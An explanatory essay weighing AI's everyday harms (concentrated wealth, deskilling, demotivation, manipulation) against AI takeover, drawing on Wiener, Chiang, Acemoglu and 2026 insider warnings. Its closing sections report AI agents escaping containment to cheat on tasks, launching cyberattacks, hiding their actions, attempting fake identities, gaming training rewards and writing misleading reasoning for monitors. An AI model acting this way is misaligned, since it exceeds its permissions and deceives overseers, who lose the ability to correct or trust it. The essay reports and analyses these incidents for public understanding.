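# The everyday harms of AI: concentrated wealth, lost skill, lost motivation and manipulation

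## What the argument claims and where it began

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that used to require human judgement, such as writing, programming, diagnosis and advice. Much of the debate about its dangers concerns takeover, the possibility that AI systems gain control over human affairs against people's will. Critics who make the everyday-harms argument think a different danger is nearer. They expect AI to stay under its owners' control, and they worry that this will make the owners richer and more powerful while everyone else becomes less capable, less motivated and easier to manipulate.

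The argument has four parts. The first is enrichment, in which the firms that own AI, and the people who own those firms, collect a growing share of what the economy produces. The second is deskilling, in which almost anyone with the right software can do work that once took years to learn. The third is demotivation, in which people who can always ask a machine stop wanting to try for themselves. The fourth is manipulation, in which whoever controls the machines can use them to shape what the public believes and buys.

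Each part could be true without the others. A firm might grow rich on software that makes its users more skilled, and a chatbot might make students lazy without making anybody rich. Proponents join the four complaints into one argument by claiming that these harms are more immediate than takeover, and often also that they make one another worse. "More immediate" here means sooner and more likely, so a person can accept the claim and still think takeover would be the worse outcome.

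### The governing machine

The idea is older than the phrase "artificial intelligence". Norbert Wiener (1894–1964), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent part of the Second World War working on how to predict the path of aircraft for anti-aircraft guns. He afterwards founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, and his book on it came out in October 1948. The Dominican friar and logician Dominique Dubarle reviewed the book in *Le Monde* on 28 December, one of the first responses to it outside specialist circles, according to Mathieu Triclot's *La machine à gouverner* (2010). Dubarle wrote about a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine.

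Dubarle arrived at the idea by extending what machines already did or seemed able to do. A gun predictor estimates where a pilot who knows he is under fire will fly next, and a chess machine picks a good move against an opponent who is also picking good moves. Dubarle imagined a machine that would gather figures on production, markets and opinion, combine them with the average psychology of human beings, and work out what a population would probably do and which policy would suit the state best. He drew on game theory, John von Neumann's mathematics of choice among rivals. A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game at once, and could leave every other player, without violence, to choose between ruin and co-operation with the plan.

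Dubarle also saw why the machine might fail. He compared human affairs to a game whose rules are incomplete and change during play, partly because the players react to each result. The Gallup poll had just forecast the wrong winner of the 1948 American presidential election. He could think of only two conditions that would make prediction stable. In the first, the mass of players is sufficiently ignorant, and a skilled player exploits this and perhaps finds a way to paralyse their awareness altogether. In the second, the players have enough goodwill to hand their decisions to a privileged few.

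The condition of an ignorant mass and a skilled player already ties the public's incompetence to its manipulation, a link central to the modern argument. But Dubarle took the ignorance as given. He did not suggest that people had once understood the game and then lost the ability, or that the machine had taken it from them. The French original, which Pièces et main d'œuvre's *Règne machinal* (2021) reprints, has *inconscience*, closer to unawareness than to ignorance, and several informed players rather than one skilled player. Unawareness is a weaker condition, since even a competent public may fail to notice what is going on. Goodwill also requires no incompetence, only a habit of deferring.

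Wiener quoted Dubarle at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950; quoted here from the 1954 revision), and his comment on the passage is the earliest clear statement of the ranking that today's critics defend. He feared that "a human being or a block of human beings" would use governing machines, which were helpless by themselves, to control everyone else. He did not fear the machine itself as a future ruler, because it was "far too crude and imperfect" to show even a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. He added that political leaders could gain such control without a machine, by using techniques so narrow and indifferent to human possibility that a machine might as well have designed them.

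The ranking depends on a premise about the machines of his day. Wiener wrote that the machine could not "yet" cope with the range of human possibility, and the present camps disagree about whether that is still true. He also worried about machines that act on purposes of their own. In the same chapter he wrote that a machine that learns, like the djinnee in the bottle, is under no obligation to decide as its users would have. His *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964) extends the warning to a machine set to win a war game, which will pursue victory even if that means exterminating its own side, unless somebody has included survival in the definition of victory. People who fear takeover can therefore claim him as a forerunner as fairly as people who fear the owners can.

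Dubarle soon softened his position. Triclot recounts that by September 1950 Dubarle was assuring readers of the review *Esprit* that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was time to think about it.

### Slave labour and the taking of profit

Wiener's economic warning was that workers would have to compete with machines. In *Cybernetics* (1948) he wrote that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no wage is low enough to let a labourer with a pick and shovel compete with a steam shovel. The second would devalue the brain, at least in its simpler and more routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters had survived the first, but the average person would have nothing left to sell. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* he argued that an automatic machine is the economic equivalent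 of slave labour, and that anyone who competes with slave labour must accept its conditions.

To judge who would gain from automation, Wiener looked at the lumber and mining industries. Industrialists there had shown few inhibitions about taking all the profit out and "letting the public pick up the pieces". He thought an owner could do the same with automation and get out before the crash reached him.

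He had already acted on this view. In August 1949 he wrote to Walter Reuther, president of the American car workers' union, that a leading corporation had asked for his advice on control mechanisms and he had refused. He warned that the technology would lead to "the factory without employees" and that the result could only be disastrous in the hands of existing industry. He first proposed that the union take part in making the machines and secure the profits for labour. This would change who owned the machines without changing the technology, which fits his view that the danger lay in ownership. If the union preferred to suppress the idea, he would support that too.

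Wiener was nearly as explicit about manipulation. He wrote that where there are many fools, knaves can profit by studying them, using radio ratings, straw votes and opinion samples to find which statements will sell a cigarette or a candidate. Wealthy men owned the newspapers, the radio and the film studios, whose output naturally expressed the opinions of their class. He qualified this argument too, saying that nobody is wholly a fool and that the average man reasons quite well about what comes to his direct attention.

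Wiener wrote less about lost skill and lost motivation. He discussed the market value of skill but hardly mentioned people getting worse at what they do. He came closest to discussing lost motivation in *God and Golem, Inc.*, where he denied that the future would be "a comfortable hammock" with robot slaves in attendance. He was warning people who hoped to rest from thinking, but he did not claim that machines weaken the will to think.

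Wiener's forecast of unemployment appears to have been wrong. He expected the new tools to be widely used within ten to twenty years and to cause a depression that would make that of the 1930s seem a pleasant joke. Time's *Come the Revolution*, a press report of the period, noted that people had been dismissing him as an alarmist. *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, a post written for a project of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI risk, compares his forecast with American unemployment, which was around 6% when he wrote and around 7% in later decades, against 20% in the Great Depression. It concludes that Wiener overlooked the forces that move displaced workers into other jobs. One commenter replied that the proportion of men in the labour force had fallen from 87.5% to 70% since 1950, which the post's author attributed largely to longer education,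 longer retirement and more women at work. Another objected that Wiener had been writing about machines that replace ordinary judgement, which had not yet arrived.

That last objection seems right. The figures show that his dates were wrong, but they cannot show what happens once a machine does an average person's thinking for less than an average person's wage. Economists still disagree about that. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), some expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others argue that widespread automation could significantly reduce employment and wages. The everyday-harms argument does not depend on mass unemployment, because income can move from workers to owners even if everybody keeps a job.

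### Terms

Several terms in this debate are easy to confuse with related ones, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the other.

*Takeover* would have occurred if, for example, the AI agents that run a firm's computers copied themselves elsewhere, defeated every attempt to shut them down, then gathered money and influence until no government could overrule them. Official documents more often use the broader term "loss of control", which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) points out that people could also cause loss of control deliberately, by releasing highly independent systems.

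*Deskilling* happens to a job, which needs less skill once a machine or a new division of labour takes over the skilled part. Wiener mentions factory inspection, where the statistician Abraham Wald and others had made the sampling of products so standard that a clerk could do it without understanding the logic behind it. The clerk lost no skill, and may have been glad of the work. *Skill loss* happens to a person, who becomes worse at doing a task unaided, as when a doctor reads scans with software for a year and then misses more tumours when the software is off. *Skill formation* is learning a skill for the first time. A student who has a chatbot write every program may never learn to find a bug.

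*Demotivation* is a decline in a person's desire to do a task, or in their persistence when it is hard. Someone who used to work on a math problem for twenty minutes and now gives up after two may be as capable as ever. A low test score can result from lost skill or demotivation, so a study has to measure effort separately, for instance by timing how long people keep trying.

*Persuasion* means changing what someone believes or chooses by communicating with them, openly or not. *Manipulation* is influence that works by hiding its purpose or bypassing the person's judgement. A chatbot is using persuasion if it says it will argue for a sugar tax and then gives its reasons. If a drinks company pays for a chatbot to pose as a neutral adviser on diet and steer users against the tax, the chatbot is manipulating them. Open argument can change opinions a lot and trickery can fail, so the size of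 the change doesn't show which was used.

The *labour share* is the part of an economy's or a business's output or income that goes to workers as pay and benefits. Suppose a bakery adds £100 of value a day and pays its bakers £60, a labour share of 60%. If a new oven raises the value added to £150 and the bakery still pays its bakers £60, the share falls to 40%, though no baker earns less. Economists call it *displacement* when machines take over tasks from workers, as when the oven also kneads the dough, and *reinstatement* when new tasks arise that need workers, such as decorating the extra cakes.

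### How to read the experiments

Much of the evidence on skill, motivation and persuasion comes from randomised experiments, in which chance decides who uses AI and who joins a control group that does not. The groups should therefore be alike on average in talent, age, mood and even traits nobody measured, so a difference between them at the end is the effect of the AI, apart from chance variation. Without random assignment, a finding that heavy chatbot users write worse essays might only mean that weak writers use chatbots more.

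Studies that count people usually report effects in percentage points, the difference between two percentages. If 40% of the control group finish a task and 50% of the AI group do, the effect is 10 points. A press release may call the same result a 25% improvement, since 50 is a quarter more than 40. Larger groups give a more precise estimate. With 500 people in each group, the usual 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 4 to 16 points. With 50 in each, it runs from about −9 to 29, so the data are compatible with both a large benefit and a modest harm.

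Scores on different scales need a common unit, and researchers use the standard deviation, a measure of how far people's answers spread. When scores follow the familiar bell curve, about two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. The effect is the difference between the group averages divided by that spread:

effect = (average of the AI group − average of the control group) ÷ standard deviation

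If the control group averages 60 marks on an unaided test, the AI group averages 57, and the standard deviation is 10, the effect size is −0.3. The average member of the AI group then scores higher than only about 38% of the control group. If the scores were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 5, the same three-mark gap would give an effect size of −0.6. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, but a small effect on something a billion people do every day can matter more than a large effect on a laboratory puzzle.

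What a study shows also depends on what the control group did, whether participants could use the AI in the final test, and how long afterwards the test took place. A study in which people perform better with the software does not show what they can do without it. Researchers cannot randomly assign AI to whole economies, so the evidence on wealth and the labour share comes mainly from comparisons over time and between firms or countries, where other causes are harder to rule out.

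There are four competing interpretations of such evidence. Defenders of the everyday-harms argument hold that concentrated wealth, lost skill, lost motivation and manipulation are nearer than an AI takeover and deserve attention before it. Their opponents give priority to preventing loss of control, because a society that has lost control of its machines may get no chance to repair anything else. A third view combines the two, holding that the everyday harms themselves lead to loss of control through gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people step by step and humans lose influence without any sudden seizure of power. Optimists instead expect AI to spread skill and income, with the most help going to people who now have the least of either.

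## The case that the everyday harms come first

People who argue that the everyday harms come first mostly ask who pays for AI and what the buyer hopes to gain, as Wiener did with the lumber industry. Ted Chiang, an American science-fiction writer and prominent critic of AI companies, raised the question in a May 2023 *New Yorker* essay, "Will A.I. Become the New McKinsey?"

### AI as a management consultant

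McKinsey is a management consultancy that advises companies on how to run their business, often including how to cut staff. *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI*, by the security expert Bruce Schneier (2023), quotes the central part of Chiang's comparison between AI and McKinsey. A former McKinsey employee called the firm "capital's willing executioners", and Chiang asked how to keep AI from playing the same role if it is a set of tools that companies buy to cut costs. He saw the same problem if AI is a program that solves whatever problems people give it. Many AI researchers dream of building a completely obedient program that keeps checking whether it has understood its instructions, and Chiang thought even that could easily do as much harm as McKinsey has.

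This argument directly challenges people who put preventing AI takeover first. An AI that always obeys will still help to close a factory if the owner asks, even though it will not seize power for itself.

Chiang also answered the objection that developers could build AI that offers only socially useful solutions. He argued that a consultancy that did the same would lose its clients, because large companies would keep hiring McKinsey, whose solutions do more for shareholders. His argument shows that one scrupulous developer can't change much alone, but it is weaker against a law that binds every developer, because companies couldn't then switch to a less scrupulous one.

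Consultants also help their clients avoid blame. A boss who wants to cut staff can hire them and then say he followed independent expert advice. Chiang thought companies were already using AI this way, blaming decisions on "the algorithm" when they had commissioned it themselves.

He asked what greater efficiency is for if the savings go only to shareholders. In a passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Artificial Intelligence McKinsey*, he urged everyone to be a Luddite, a term that comes from the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s. He meant someone who cares more about economic justice than about the growth of private capital, and he complained that people treat any critic of capitalism as an enemy of technology and progress.

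Chiang does not expect a takeover. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* describes an earlier essay in which Chiang disputed the "intelligence explosion", the idea that AI programs will design better and better versions of themselves without end. He told TIME that a computer that makes itself superintelligent is an interesting story idea, and that he finds it jarring to hear people discuss it as a real prospect. He has also doubted the technology's ordinary usefulness. In Michigan Public's *Writer Ted Chiang on AI and grappling with big ideas* (2024), he predicted that companies would rush to adopt generative AI to save money and might destroy entire industries before they noticed that it was not very effective. That doubt now looks wrong in programming and mathematics, but the comparison with McKinsey does not depend on it, because a competent consultant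 can eliminate more jobs than an incompetent one.

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *Separating AI's Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems*, illustrate the same argument with a doctor whose AI assistant saves her several hours a day. She could spend those hours listening to patients and explaining things, or the managers of her practice could give her five times as many patients and fire the other four doctors. The software is the same in both cases, and Schneier and Sanders think market incentives will determine which happens. They therefore criticise proposals to pause AI research or stop building data centres, which would slow the technology but leave the incentives unchanged. A reader replied under the essay that cheap, easy hacking is dangerous in anybody's hands. That seems right, so ownership cannot explain every danger of AI, though it may still explain what happens to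 the doctor.

### How the harm would come about

Chiang predicted what companies would do but did not work out the economics. Acemoğlu (2023) worked out much of it in *Harms of AI*. Daron Acemoğlu is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who shared the 2024 Nobel prize for work on how institutions shape prosperity. The essay covers the control of data, the labour market and political discourse, and includes a small mathematical model for most of the harms.

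His argument about data starts from the fact that one person's data reveal something about other people. In his model, the information that leaks about a user is the amount by which the platform's guesses about her improve:

leaked information = variance of her type − mean squared error of the platform's best guess

Suppose that Ann and Beth have similar tastes, with a correlation of 0.9, and that either woman's data alone would remove 50% of the platform's uncertainty about her. Once Ann has sold her data, the platform has already removed 41% of its uncertainty about Beth. Beth's own data would raise this to 63%, so she gives up only 22 percentage points of privacy by selling and will accept less than half the price she would otherwise have asked. Ann expects Beth to sell, so she reasons the same way. Both sell for a low price, even if each values her privacy somewhat more than the platform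 values the data. A second platform bidding for users can make the problem worse.

Data can also weaken competition between sellers. In another of the essay's models, two firms sell to customers whose tastes they can't observe. If a perfectly suited product is worth £10 to a buyer and a completely unsuited one £6, competition leads each firm to charge £4, and the average buyer gets £5.67 more in value than they pay. Then one firm uses AI to learn its own customers' tastes, tailors the product to each of them and charges £10. Its rival, now under less pressure, raises its price to £9.75. The average buyer's gain falls to 8 pence. The products suit people better than before and the total benefit is slightly larger, but nearly all of it goes to the firms.

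That example involves no trickery, but a platform can manipulate customers when it can predict which products will tempt them now and cost them more later. Acemoğlu mentions that the American chain store Target worked out which customers were pregnant and sent them disguised advertisements for baby products. Shoppers have usually learned to resist old sales tricks, but he argues that AI improves the tricks faster than shoppers can learn to resist them. Manipulation is worse for society than high prices, because people end up with worse products as well as less money.

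In Acemoğlu's account, the effect of automation on workers depends on how much better the machine is than the worker. Automation displaces workers from tasks, but it also lowers costs, which can raise demand for labour elsewhere. Suppose a clerk costs £100 a day and a program that does the same work costs £98. The firm saves £2, too little to create much work for anyone else, and the clerk loses £100 if he can't find another job. In that case, society has spent £98 to replace labour it could have had for nothing. A program that costs £10 would save £90, which could lower prices and pay for new jobs. Acemoğlu and his co-author Pascual Restrepo call technologies like the £98 program "so-so technologies". In their model, even very productive automation reduces labour's share of income, but so-so automation can also reduce wages and employment.

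He gave several reasons to expect so-so AI. Developers were aiming it at tasks that people already do well, such as using language and solving problems. Large technology companies had built their business on replacing people with algorithms, and the American tax code favours software over labour. Siddarth, Acemoğlu and colleagues, in *How AI Fails Us*, also blame the field's ambition to build autonomous systems that outperform people, which they say tends to concentrate power in an engineering elite.

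The essay discusses skill in terms of economies of scope, meaning that doing one task teaches a person something useful for another. Students still learn arithmetic, though calculators are far better at it, because it helps them with other mathematical reasoning. If a firm hands the routine half of a job to AI, its staff may get worse at the half that needs judgement. Acemoğlu has since applied a similar idea to society as a whole. According to neosimbionte, in *AI Will Not End Human Knowledge*, Acemoğlu's February 2026 working paper with Kong and Ozdaglar models AI that improves people's decisions today but weakens their incentive to maintain collective knowledge.

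AI also makes it easier for employers to watch their workers. An employer who can see everything workers do can get the same effort for lower pay. This moves money from workers to owners, even if output doesn't rise.

On politics, Acemoğlu considers a social media platform that wants people to share as much as possible. When most news is reliable, the platform gains by showing each side the other's stories. It does better to keep the sides apart when much of the news is unreliable, because opponents would denounce a false story and interrupt its spread. AI makes this separation possible by working out which side each user is on. Governments can also use AI to identify dissenters before they organise, and rulers who no longer fear protest have less reason to compromise. Workers similarly lose influence, because they win concessions by refusing to work, and a strike puts little pressure on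 an owner whose machines do most of the work. Workers would lose this influence even if AI were more than a so-so technology, and they would lose more of it once AI could do nearly everything.

### What Acemoğlu claimed in 2023 and what he says now

Acemoğlu called his arguments theoretical and wrote that there was "no conclusive evidence suggesting that these costs are imminent or substantial". He still believed that several of the costs were real and might multiply. He thought fears of superhuman machines turning against people were "somewhat overblown" and often a distraction from nearer problems, though the risk deserved monitoring and preparation. The essay therefore shows how the everyday harms could come about, but it is weak evidence that they had arrived or would be large.

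In 2026 Acemoglu rated AI's abilities more highly than before and sounded more alarmed about it. Fortune (2026) reported in June that he thinks the largest AI companies fit his definition of "extractive" institutions almost perfectly, because of their concentrated ownership, their hold over regulators and their demand for data and attention. In an August interview with Lichtenberg (2026), *Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu says AI and liberal democracy share the same crisis*, he said that only someone with their head in the sand could still call AI a "stochastic parrot", a program that merely strings plausible words together, and he praised its mathematical proofs. But he saw little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and said that employment in customer service had barely changed. He was still "very worried" about what would happen if society did not redirect AI now, and doubted that liberal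 democracy could survive if half the population or more had no work. His alarm is about the future, and his account of the labour market gives little support to the idea that mass displacement had already begun.

Acemoğlu's view of uncontrolled AI is less clear. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he suggested in September that such behaviour comes from "distorted intelligence". He suspected that the models were pursuing training targets that nobody can fully specify, and he called them a "brittle house of cards" rather than something racing toward superintelligence. He agreed that they were acting against human objectives, but asked whose objectives those were, since the leaders of AI companies and American workers want different things. In *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, the economist Joshua Gans (2026) replied that a system can be both superintelligent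 and distorted, and that AI safety researchers have traditionally feared exactly this. Gans is more convincing here, because an agent that breaks into other people's computers is not under proper control, however brittle its intelligence. Acemoğlu himself now wants to confine AI to safe domains, which goes beyond the worry that it will serve its owners too well.

### Counting the neglected research

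Many who make the everyday-harms argument add that experts focus on the wrong harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard, two computer scientists at the University of Copenhagen, tried to measure this in *Brainrot* (May 2026). They studied skill loss, which they call "deskilling", and addiction to chatbots.

They first searched for keywords in the technical documents that seven developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek, had published with their models between 2022 and 2025. They then read the passages to check that the words were used in the relevant sense. The developers had paid attention to hate speech and harmful content from early on, and more recently to hacking and weapons, but had said little about skill loss or addiction.

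They then ran a similar search on the titles and abstracts of papers at the leading machine learning and computational linguistics conferences. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 were about safety and only 10 were about threats to users' cognition or mental health. They found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling.

Chalkidis and Søgaard offer five explanations, which they say rest heavily on their own perception:

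- The law obliges companies to deal with discrimination and illegal content.
- Companies lose customers over false or offensive answers, but have no commercial reason to encourage people to use their products less.
- An offensive sentence is there on the screen, while a decline in skill or mental health is hard to spot early.
- Researchers who need to publish prefer problems with ready data and quick progress.
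- Industry has the money, the computing power and much of the talent, so universities tend to follow its agenda.

The count is rough. The keywords for deskilling were "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so the search could miss a paper about students' critical thinking that used none of them. There were also too many papers for the two researchers to check every result by hand. This probably doesn't change the main finding. Even if the search missed nine out of ten relevant papers, the true number would be about 100, or 0.6% of the total.

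The choice of conferences matters more. The studies of lost skill that Chalkidis and Søgaard cite appeared in places such as a gastroenterology journal and a conference on human-computer interaction. They also cite a four-week study of emotional dependence among nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users, which the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. So the count shows that people who publish on how to build AI rarely study these harms, while researchers elsewhere do. It can't show that fear of takeover has crowded out work on skill or addiction, because it did not include research on loss of control, and the areas that received more attention were discrimination, harmful content, malicious use and false information.

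### The premises and three meanings of "more immediate"

Calling the everyday harms "more immediate" than a takeover can mean that they will come sooner, that they are more likely, or that they are worse. The first section used the phrase to mean both sooner and more likely, but the three claims need different premises.

| | Premise | What would settle it | Where the argument needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
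| 1 | Firms and governments can gain from uses of AI that leave other people worse off. | Evidence | All three readings |
| 2 | They will do this enough to cause serious harm to incomes, skill, motivation or public judgement. | Evidence | All three readings |
| 3 | That harm will come before any takeover. | Evidence and forecasts | Sooner |
| 4 | That harm is more probable than a takeover. | Evidence and forecasts | Likelier |
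| 5 | That harm outweighs a takeover, allowing for how probable each is. | Forecasts and a value judgement | Worse |
| 6 | The everyday harms get too little attention, and more would reduce them. | Evidence | To give them priority |
| 7 | Society should deal first with the danger that is sooner, likelier or worse, depending on the reading. | A value judgement | To give them priority |

The claim that the everyday harms come first is easiest to defend if "first" means "sooner". Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* contrasts the Amazon warehouse worker, whose movements an algorithm already directs, with a superintelligence that remains theoretical. Someone who expects an AI takeover in 2040 can accept this without changing their mind. But knowing which harm comes sooner does not settle which to work on first. A town may need to start on its flood defences before it has mended every pothole,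 even though the potholes are already doing damage.

Chiang holds the *likelier* reading, since he regards self-improving superintelligence as fiction. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a related view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and reject the picture of it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *Hack Apocalypse Now* (2026), the economist Paul Krugman begins his list of worries with AI's "anti-labor bias" and the slide into oligarchy. He then jokes that Anthropic, an AI developer, tells him AI may wipe out the human race and that this is why he should buy the company's shares. The joke expresses a common suspicion that talk of extinction is advertising. But a company's motive for making a forecast has little bearing on whether the forecast is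 true, and supporting the *likelier* reading requires an estimate of how probable a takeover is.

The case is easier to defend if the size of each harm is multiplied by its probability, since hardly anyone claims that the everyday harms would be worse than a takeover if both happened. Suppose serious everyday harm is 90% likely and a takeover 1% likely. The everyday harms then count for more only if a takeover would be less than 90 times as bad. Someone who thinks a takeover could kill everyone will put the ratio much higher than that, so a defender of the case has to argue either that the 1% is far too high or that the everyday harms are much graver than lower pay and weaker skills. Acemoğlu gives some support for the graver view, arguing that damage to democracy is hard to repair because it weakens the public scrutiny that could hold to account the people who profit from it.

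## The case that loss of control comes first, and the view that everyday harms lead to it

People who put loss of control first usually accept that AI will lower some wages and weaken some skills before it threatens anyone's life. They rank loss of control higher because they think a society can recover from low wages or poor schooling but not from extinction. Voters can tax the owners of AI, and schools can teach later students the skills that earlier ones missed. If AI systems killed everyone, or kept people from ever regaining control, nobody could correct the mistake. Researchers call either outcome an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both human extinction and a permanent collapse of humanity's potential.

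### Comparing expected losses

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) defends putting loss of control first with a rule from ordinary safety work that the worse a failure would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out not to be heart attacks, because missing a real one can be fatal. Price takes a rough ceiling on acceptable risk from commercial aviation, which he estimates has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. He thinks a technology that could cause human extinction should be at least that safe.

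The comparison with everyday harms needs a common unit. Suppose it is 90% likely that AI will leave people poorer, less skilled and easier to fool, and that this takes 2% off the value of each person's life. The expected loss is 0.9 × 2%, or 1.8% of a life per person. A takeover that kills everyone costs each person a whole life, so its expected loss is simply its probability. The two losses are equal when

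probability of takeover = probability of everyday harm × share of a life's value it destroys

Above that break-even probability, takeover is the larger expected loss. The result also depends on whether future people count and whether the everyday harm is permanent. The table shows the break-even probability assuming 100 later generations, each as large as the present one.

| Share of a life's value lost to everyday harm | Only people now alive count | Later generations count, harm lasts one generation | Later generations count, harm is permanent |
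|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% | 0.018% | 1.8% |
| 10% | 9% | 0.09% | 9% |

Someone who thinks a takeover is 10% likely will rank it first in every case, though only narrowly if the everyday harm is grave and permanent. Someone who thinks it is 1% likely will rank it first only if they count harm to later generations and the everyday harm can be repaired. The argument for ranking takeover first therefore depends mostly on its being irreversible, and a defender of the everyday-harms argument can answer it by showing that concentrated wealth or a manipulated public would also last.

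The case for putting takeover first also needs some reason to think that effort can reduce the risk, because money may do more good when spent on a smaller expected loss. If a billion dollars could either halve the everyday harm in the 2% example or cut the chance of takeover from 10% to 9.99%, spending it on the everyday harm would do 90 times as much good for people now alive.

### Are the probabilities only guesses?

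In September 2026, Jacob Coxon had just resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, accusing AI firms of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance of AI killing all humans at "greater than 10 percent within the next decade", according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that he also said current risks are low, so his estimate is mostly about systems that nobody has built. His estimate is not unusual. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine learning researcher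 gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe, and 10% when the question was specifically about losing control of advanced AI.

A few days later, Gold (2026), a software engineer, called publishing such a number "wildly irresponsible" in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*. An epidemiologist who forecasts deaths can study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an AI-caused extinction or has a record of predicting one. Gold thinks journalists hear "10%" from a scientist with an impressive title and assume it is based on data, when it is only a personal degree of belief. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor make the same complaint about governments relying on such estimates, and note that governments don't worry much about alien invasions either. More data on today's AI would not help much.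 In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that a trendline of deaths caused by AI so far would probably imply a very low risk of extinction, but it would describe current technology rather than the future systems people fear.

Price replies that people who manage risks often have to work with rough numbers. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers put the risk of a catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that NASA's engineers put it at about 1 in 100. NASA had to decide whether to launch without large statistical trials. Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others check who predicts AI progress well. Nobody would survive to score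 a correct forecast of extinction, but others can score the same forecasters on nearer questions, such as when AI will reach a given ability.

Gold is right that 10% is not a measurement, and it would be a mistake to base policy on the difference between 10% and 5%. But not knowing the probability of takeover doesn't make it low. Anyone who sets takeover aside is acting as if its probability were below the break-even point, and that needs defending as much as Hubinger's figure does. The comparison with aliens doesn't justify doing so, because companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and some of the people doing the work say they can't control it.

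A different objection is that an argument of this form can justify almost anything. In the problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises or threatens something so enormous that even a one-in-a-trillion chance of it outweighs every ordinary concern. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are much higher than that. This answer works well for the 1.8% and 9% thresholds in the table, but less well for the 0.018% threshold, because adding more future generations could make that threshold as small as anyone liked. The case for putting takeover first is therefore most convincing when it relies on people already alive and on a probability of several per cent.

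### The warnings and incidents of 2026

Hubinger was one of many insiders to speak out in 2026. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that senior employees are more worried than junior ones, and that researchers only have methods to "nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan also reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July asking for tools to slow automated AI development. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) wrote that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI agents smarter than any person, and that competition pushes every company to spend too little on safety.

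Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, went further in October. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), he asked researchers who care about safety to quit. He argued that safety work inside the companies doesn't slow the race enough, partly because it can conflict with getting the next model ready to ship. He admitted that he had once played down the risks because he wanted to keep doing work he loved. His advice on where to work calls for caution because he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI and that he says needs more people. But his account of the risk matches what many people still inside the companies say.

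In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. The article drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models that cheat to earn rewards in training and write misleading reasoning for the people who monitor them. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. Anonymous sources can't show how common these fears are among thousands of employees, but they show that the disagreement extends to people who have seen the unreleased systems.

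Krugman joked that such warnings are advertising, but advertising is a poor explanation for resignations, or for employees telling a reporter that they fear their executives will choose profit over safety. Investors were not put off, however. According to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in November in the largest share sale on record, one day after a public statement on its risk-taking that now has over 1,000 signatories.

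Events in 2026 also gave the warnings some support, as AI agents repeatedly acted outside their instructions. *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* reports that agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, launched coordinated cyberattacks and tried to avoid detection. The UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during security tests, including attempts to create fake online identities, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

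Wiener feared owners more than machines because he thought the machine was too crude to show any independent purpose. These incidents undermine that reason, since an agent that breaks out of a test and hides what it did is no longer crude in that sense. Chiang's example of an obedient program, which does harm only because its owner asks it to, now covers only part of the problem. Still, Bengio describes agents cheating at tasks people had given them. This is closer to the war-game machine in *God and Golem, Inc.*, which pursues victory too literally, than to a machine trying to take power. People also found out what the agents had done, and both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated. A takeover would require AI systems to keep control after people had noticed and tried to stop them. The incidents make that more plausible than it was in 1950 or even in 2023, but they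 don't show how likely it is.

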